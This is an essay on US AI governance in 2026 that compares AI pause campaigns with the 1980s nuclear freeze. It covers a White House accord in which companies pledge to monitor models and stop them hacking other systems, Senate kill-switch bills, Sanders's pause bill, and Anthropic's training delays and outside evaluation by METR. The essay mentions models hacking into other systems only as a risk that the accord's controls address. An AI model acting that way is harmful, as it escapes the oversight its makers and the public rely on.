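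On 29 September, Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). For a year, campaigners had been asking governments to prohibit superintelligence, by which they meant a future system rather than today's. If the word comes to mean all AI, a ban on superintelligence will sound like a ban on programs people already use. The order could have this effect even if Trump wasn't thinking of the campaigners, and the White House's stated aim was to convey the technology's promise.

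### A one-page accord

That day Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use and stop them from hacking into other systems. Each would also set up an internal team to check these controls, work with an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

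The accord addresses the fear behind the pause campaigns without slowing AI development. A company could keep every promise in it and train its next model twice as fast. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." START, as a substitute for the freeze, offered cuts that a freeze did not. The accord offers no comparable gain over the pause campaigners' own proposals.

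The accord was also a lighter measure than the administration's previous one, a voluntary system Trump ordered in June in which the government would examine the most advanced models before companies released them. Kumari explains in *US AI accord* that the accord has no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose who checks its work.

The case for the accord is that it may be a first stage. Its signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with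 signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees "will aim to" meet by the same January date. These steps are small, but reporters can now ask whether each company took them.

A second initiative is less clearly a step towards safety rules. In October Trump formed a "Super Intelligence Force", which CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) linked to his meeting with the company heads. The force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, but Trump also gave it the job of keeping the United States ahead of the rest of the world.

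The White House has also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei praised in his November essay. The hotline would help the two governments deal with an accident but would not limit what either country builds, so it falls far short of the treaty that Stop the AI Race wants. Still, a mutual pause would require the governments to be talking to each other, and the freeze movement lacked such talks after Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983. The hotline may therefore be more useful to pause campaigners than the accord.

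Neither government has shown interest in using it to discuss a slowdown. Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, and China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### No vote on a pause

The House first voted on a freeze 21 months after the first Massachusetts ballots. Neither chamber of Congress appears to have voted on an AI pause by early December 2026. Sanders has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause other advanced systems until new safety rules are in place. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so he will have to introduce it again.

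Senators have instead tried to pass narrower AI bills by unanimous consent, a procedure for uncontroversial business in which a single objection can stop a bill. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried this with a bill requiring advanced models to have a "kill switch". Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the requirement could cover even the software doctors use for prescriptions (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul offered a committee to study the risks of superintelligence, but Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay. Two weeks later a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

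Sponsors risked almost nothing by making these attempts. The attempts also leave less of a record than the Senate's 1983 vote to table the freeze, which forced 98 senators to take a side. After Paul objected, voters outside Louisiana and Kentucky still could not tell where their senators stood on a kill switch.

Other efforts have made less progress. In mid-September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) presented this as an unusual show of agreement. By the end of the month broader talks between the parties had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). That report appeared on the morning of 29 September, before the White House announced the accord, so the accord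 did not cause the talks to stall, though it may have made it easier for senators not to resume them.

The closest thing to a symbolic vote in 2026 was on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to make companies, rather than households, pay for the new power lines and plants that data centres need. The bill would only have required state regulators to consider such a rule. The House passed it 417 to 3. The Senate voted 57 to 43 to advance it, three short of the 60 votes it needed, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, said, "Not a single company has to comply with it."

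In 1983 supporters of the freeze accepted a weak resolution because they hoped to build on it. In 2026 most Senate Democrats refused a weak bill and demanded a binding one, which suggests that some politicians are wary of votes that only look like action. But their motives were mixed, since the vote came weeks before the midterm elections and the bill's main Republican sponsor, Jon Husted of Ohio, was in a close race against a Democrat.

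### Is the pause becoming a Democratic cause?

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency" and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. He is an independent who sits with the Democrats, and much of his speech would not appeal to conservatives. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* quotes his attack on the influence of "Big Tech oligarchs" on Congress and describes his proposal with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, for a moratorium on new data centres. Both are prominent on the left, so opponents can easily present the demand as theirs.

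The freeze started out more bipartisan in Congress, where a Democrat and a Republican led the Senate resolution, and the movement became partisan only in 1984.

There is better evidence of conservative support outside Congress. Steve Bannon signed the 2025 superintelligence statement, which had more than 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called its backers a "bipartisan coalition". Republican senators have also moved towards regulation. On 30 September Hawley called for laws making companies liable for harm caused by recklessly designed AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* contrasts him with the many Republicans who worry more about competing with China.

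But Hawley and Kennedy want to regulate AI rather than pause it. Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He also rejected the help that executives had offered, answering "no, no, no" to an antitrust exemption and a role for companies in writing the rules. His liability law might make companies more careful, and so slower, but it would not limit how capable their models could become.

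Republicans disagree about AI regulation, while the best-known advocates of a pause in Congress come from the left. Campaigners could still change that by finding a Republican to sponsor the next version of Sanders's bill. Without one, the pause demand will be more closely tied to one side in the next Congress than the freeze was in March 1982.

The midterms did not settle whether AI pause demands are being absorbed. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports Sanders's claim that voters had responded well to candidates who opposed the rapid advance of AI "in every part of this country". He also said that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to stop or limit data centres. Townhall, a conservative outlet, counted 40 of 41. By either count, opponents won about 98% of these local decisions, which would be hard to do in Democratic towns alone. Opposition to data centres, at least, crosses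 party lines as support for the freeze did in 1980.

### Do data centres and jobs take attention from a pause?

Politicians can satisfy many opponents of data centres without slowing AI. Someone who voted against a data centre because of electricity prices may be content if the company pays for its own power, and the Ratepayer Protection Act was an attempt to offer roughly that. The Senate Republicans' campaign committee had warned in a memo that data centres were an "anchor" around Senator Husted's neck. The issue is therefore strong enough to worry a sitting senator, but the Act, the remedy he chose, did not address the danger of losing control of AI.

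Job losses raise a similar problem, because governments could respond with retraining, benefits or taxes on companies without a pause. Hawley, too, said he wanted to hold the companies accountable "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world". He was partly criticising executives who warn of disaster without accepting liability, but pause campaigners give the same warnings.

Sanders's own record is evidence on the other side. In December 2025 he argued for a pause mainly because of the threat to jobs and the power of technology billionaires. "What are they gonna do when people have no jobs?" he asked in an interview reported in Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*. A year later he still mentioned jobs, but he called AI's effect on "the very future of the human race" his greatest concern, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a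 national emergency’ in Senate speech*. His economic worries came first and did not displace his fear of extinction. But he is one politician, and few voters follow AI as closely.

In 1982 unemployment, a largely unrelated problem, pushed nuclear war down the list of public concerns. In 2026 the same companies are behind the data centres, the feared job losses and the most advanced models, so a campaigner who meets an angry resident at a planning hearing at least has a common opponent to talk about. Whether that resident will then support a pause depends on local conversations like those freeze volunteers had over their petitions, and no poll has yet shown how often these work.

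### What the companies actually stopped

AI companies have delayed some of their own work, which the freeze movement never persuaded a missile maker to do. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the July attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause training its models. Anthropic has moved the start of its next large training run from November to January and held back the general release of its newest models. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

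Four questions help to distinguish a real concession from co-optation: whether the step is binding, whether it has a date, whether outsiders can check it, and whether breaking it would have serious consequences. The House's 1983 freeze resolution fails all four. The 1992 law on nuclear testing passes because Congress controlled the money, set a date for testing to end and could rely on foreign governments to notice an explosion. The table applies the same questions to the steps of 2026.

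| Step | Binding? | Dated? | Checked by outsiders? | Costly to break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" statement | No | No | Nothing to check | No |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | No | Began in autumn 2026 | Yes, METR | Some loss of trust |
| White House accord | No | Yes, since 3 December | Partly, by auditors the companies hire | Little |
| US-China hotline | Not on development | No | No | No |
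| Anthropic's training delay | No | Until January at least | Possibly, by METR | Little |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | 14 days for each model | Possibly, by METR | Little |
| Sanders's pause bill, if passed | Yes | Until safety rules exist | Depends on those rules | Yes |

Letting outside evaluators assess their models is the companies' strongest concession. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. In November it published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The arrangement is producing more than publicity, since that finding was hardly reassuring. But being able to report that development is speeding up doesn't give an evaluator the power to slow it.

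Tech Trenches argues that outsiders could not check Anthropic's training delay, because they had not seen the original November date and will not see the day training starts. The blog still accepts that the delay happened. Anthropic had told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Amodei announced it to the public as a safety measure only after the shares were on sale. The delay is probably real, but Anthropic decides when its own safety work is good enough to end it.

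The 14-day wait is weaker than the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants in law. If a company finished a frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of capabilities research about 12% of the time, and the longer wait 50% to 75%. Researchers could still use the previous model, so either wait would slow research by less than these percentages. Anthropic also exempts safety and security research, and decides for itself what qualifies.

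The training delay has limits too. According to UA.News, Anthropic has continued smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the lost time. Its competitors have no obligation to wait. On 1 December, the day after Amodei's essay, Amazon released a large open model that customers can modify and run on their own machines.

The best argument that Amodei is conceding something is his request for a law that would bind his own company. It would require risk assessments before each training run and let a regulator block the release of a dangerous model. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day with vaguer proposals for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence could surpass people, and for shared standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. Neither company asked for a pause. If Congress passed something like Amodei's plan, campaigners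 would have an enforceable limit on speed, but the government and the industry could then say they had already acted.

It is also hard to show that the campaigns won any of this. In 1982 Reagan's aides discussed in writing how to co-opt the freeze movement. No comparable document has come out of the White House or an AI company. Amodei attributes his change of mind to the Hugging Face attack and to AI's growing role in building AI. The same frightening events could have prompted both his essays and the marches.

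The companies' steps have not visibly reduced the pressure for a pause so far, either. Irreplaceable held its national walkout three weeks after the accord, and Public Citizen filed its lawsuit three weeks after that. The effect on Congress could take longer to appear, because lawmakers can now wait for the companies' audits before deciding whether to legislate.

A weak offer can also become stronger later. Reagan's START proposal of 1982 would have failed all four tests, but nine years later it was a treaty with limits that each side could verify. The accord could do the same if Congress made its audits compulsory. Campaigners would then have won outside inspection of AI companies, but the companies could keep building more capable models, as missile makers kept building more capable missiles under START.
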